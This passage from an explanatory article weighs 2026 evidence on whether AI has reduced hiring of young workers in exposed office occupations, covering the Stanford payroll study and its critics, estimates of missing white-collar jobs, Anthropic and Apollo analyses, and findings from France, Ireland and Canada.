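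Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only cancelled out the boom. By November 2022, exposed occupations were back to about where they had been before the pandemic. A return to normal should have ended there, but these occupations lost another 17 points.

This is a good argument against over-hiring as the whole explanation. But the exposed occupations lost ground at about the same rate before and after ChatGPT, roughly five points a year. AI could have become the cause in late 2022 and happened to continue the decline at almost exactly the old rate, but a clear acceleration would have been much better evidence of its effect.

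Because over-hiring was worst in technology, the researchers also repeated the analysis without computer occupations and then without technology firms. The results hardly changed, so neither the slump in software jobs nor the tax rule that made developers more expensive can explain the gap by itself.

#### Remote work

Companies may hire fewer beginners when staff work from home, because beginners are harder to train remotely. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler analysed online career profiles and job advertisements in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) and found that the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

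In the ADP data, remote work explains only about three of the 18 points. Young people also lost ground in exposed occupations that usually can't be done from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow Lambert and Schindler's method closely and still found a link with AI exposure, so they think the disagreement comes from differences between the data sets. Nobody has yet shown which data set reflects employment more accurately.

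#### Education

Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees weakens the AI explanation the most. It halves the difference, from 18 points to nine, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. In a second sample, of firms with records since 2021, the difference falls from 19 points to six and is no longer statistically significant. The cause could instead be something that hurt young graduates in general, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic.

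The researchers reply that the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, it will hurt occupations full of graduates the most. The researchers treat nine and 18 points as the ends of a range.

AI's effect is hard to separate from graduates' troubles because exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% of its workers with degrees. But graduates' troubles can't explain why exposed occupations also did worse than others among jobs where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

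#### An unrepresentative sample

Compared with US employers as a whole, ADP's customers include too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. In the American Community Survey, a national survey by the Census Bureau, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The survey estimate's confidence interval includes zero.

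The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in the two sources, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Their results differed for education, health care and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in those sectors grew much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

Part of the disagreement may come from changes in how the Census Bureau adjusts the survey to match the population. If the survey is right, though, some young people who couldn't find office jobs in finance or consulting found jobs in hospitals, schools and government. The 19% figure would then be fairly accurate for some industries but much too high for the country as a whole. The researchers warn against applying it to the whole economy.

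### Are 1.5 million office jobs missing?

The Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, used a simpler method in their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They estimated that if US white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer.

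The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. If white-collar employment had been expected to grow half a percentage point a year more slowly since the end of 2019, the expected number of jobs would be about 32.2 million and the shortfall about 350,000. If expected growth had been two-thirds of a point slower, there would be no shortfall. A slowdown of that size would not be surprising in a country with an ageing population and little net immigration.

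Other choices make the number larger. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) estimates 2.3 million missing jobs, using hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019. That period excludes the recession of 2008 and 2009, so its trend is steeper. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses another pre-pandemic trend and estimates 3 million, or 2 million after a generous allowance for error. The estimates may also cover slightly different industries. Still, a figure that can range from 350,000 to 3 million is little help in estimating how many jobs AI has replaced.

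The report's more useful finding, which doesn't depend on a trend, is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Slower population growth can't easily explain that difference. But the decline began less than five months after ChatGPT's release, so something other than AI must have started it.

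The researchers say the shortfall in workers came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They also found that in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed in the wider economy. This supports the Stanford finding about young workers, although the gap in advertisements is much smaller than 19%.

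The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may explain some of the missing jobs. Axios argues that companies correcting their over-hiring would not still be cutting jobs after three years. That is a reasonable argument for another cause, but the cause could be offshoring or ordinary software instead of AI.

### No extra unemployment in exposed occupations

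Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, looked at unemployment instead of employment and wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with Dario Amodei's forecast of mass white-collar unemployment.

McCrory found in Bureau of Labor Statistics data that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. His measure of exposure improves on ratings of what AI could do because it also reflects what people use Claude for at work.

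McCrory thinks the effect has been small because AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", meaning that it is very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. People use Claude for at least some tasks in many occupations, but there is no occupation in which they use it for every task. Users who know their field well also get better results and recover more easily from AI's mistakes, which makes experienced staff more valuable. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

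However, unemployment is a poor measure of a hiring slowdown. Government statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked as an analyst can't count as an unemployed analyst, and if she takes a job in a café, she isn't unemployed. McCrory's result is therefore good evidence that AI has not pushed many experienced workers into unemployment, but it would look much the same whether or not AI had made it harder for beginners to find jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory's earlier study for Anthropic found suggestive evidence that hiring of young workers had slowed in exposed occupations.

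McCrory works for Anthropic, which sells AI and would benefit if the public worried less about job losses. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned of job losses, so it is unclear which view serves the company's commercial interest.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) also found no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, again using data on how people use Claude. But they found that real wage growth had slowed by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations since 2023, and concluded that companies were taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

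Edlich and Slok's conclusion about pay is doubtful. The slowdown was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while top earners, who include many of the heaviest users of AI, showed no significant effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little relationship between exposure to AI and base pay. Edlich and Slok's employment result covers each occupation as a whole, so, like McCrory's, it could miss losses that occurred only among young workers.

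### France, Ireland and Canada

The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports a fall in hiring in France similar to the one in the United States. Since the end of 2022, young people in France have been getting fewer permanent contracts, and the fall has been larger in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work.

The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Some of the young people who missed out on these contracts may have found temporary jobs or stayed in the jobs they had, so the number out of work may have risen by less than 75,000 a year.

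Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at companies that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies. The French labour market therefore looks much like the American one, with fewer people starting or leaving jobs, which is hardest on those looking for a first job.

Remote work is a possible rival explanation in France too. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office occupations fell 28% and that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. The comparison of companies also has a weakness, because successful companies may be more likely to adopt AI. They might have grown faster than other companies even without it, which would hide any jobs it replaced.

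An Irish government report similarly found that AI had affected work mainly through "changes in hiring and entry" rather than by displacing existing staff, Gizmodo reported. As an example of reduced hiring without layoffs, Gizmodo cited the accounting firm PwC, whose global chairman said AI was the reason it had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026.

Canada is the main exception. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Employers there also hired fewer young people, but hiring fell even in occupations with little exposure to AI, so the most likely cause is something that affects young people across occupations, such as a weak economy.

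The Canadian result shows that a fall in youth hiring is not, by itself, evidence of an AI effect. A study also has to show that exposed occupations did worse than others, as the American and French studies do. The Canadian result doesn't show that their findings are wrong, since companies in different countries may adopt AI at different speeds.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

According to the studies, AI has not caused mass layoffs. US workers in exposed occupations are not leaving their jobs at a higher rate than before, and fewer contracts are ending in France. US employers have also announced few layoffs that they blame on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one partial exception, a California study of unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations.

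The studies disagree less about young people than the headlines imply, because they measured different things. McCrory's July analysis measured unemployment, and Edlich and Slok's covered workers of all ages. The Stanford, French and Irish studies and the earlier one by Massenkoff and McCrory all examined hiring and found signs of an effect on it.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Iscenko and Millet reject the AI explanation for the US data, and Statistics Canada did not find the pattern that AI should produce. But the age pattern and the link with automated use are hard to explain with interest rates or over-hiring, so AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations in the United States. The true effect is probably well below 19%, because adjusting for education halves the estimate and the national survey shows a much smaller gap.

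Nobody can yet say whether AI has reduced total employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a June 2026 paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), says that studies can't determine the overall effect because too little time has passed and companies still make only modest use of AI. Comparisons between occupations don't show whether AI has replaced more jobs than it has created. Any overall loss in 2026 was too small to stand out in the US totals.

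The data also end too early to show how the latest models affected employment. The Stanford payroll records stop in June 2026, before the top AI agent score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled.
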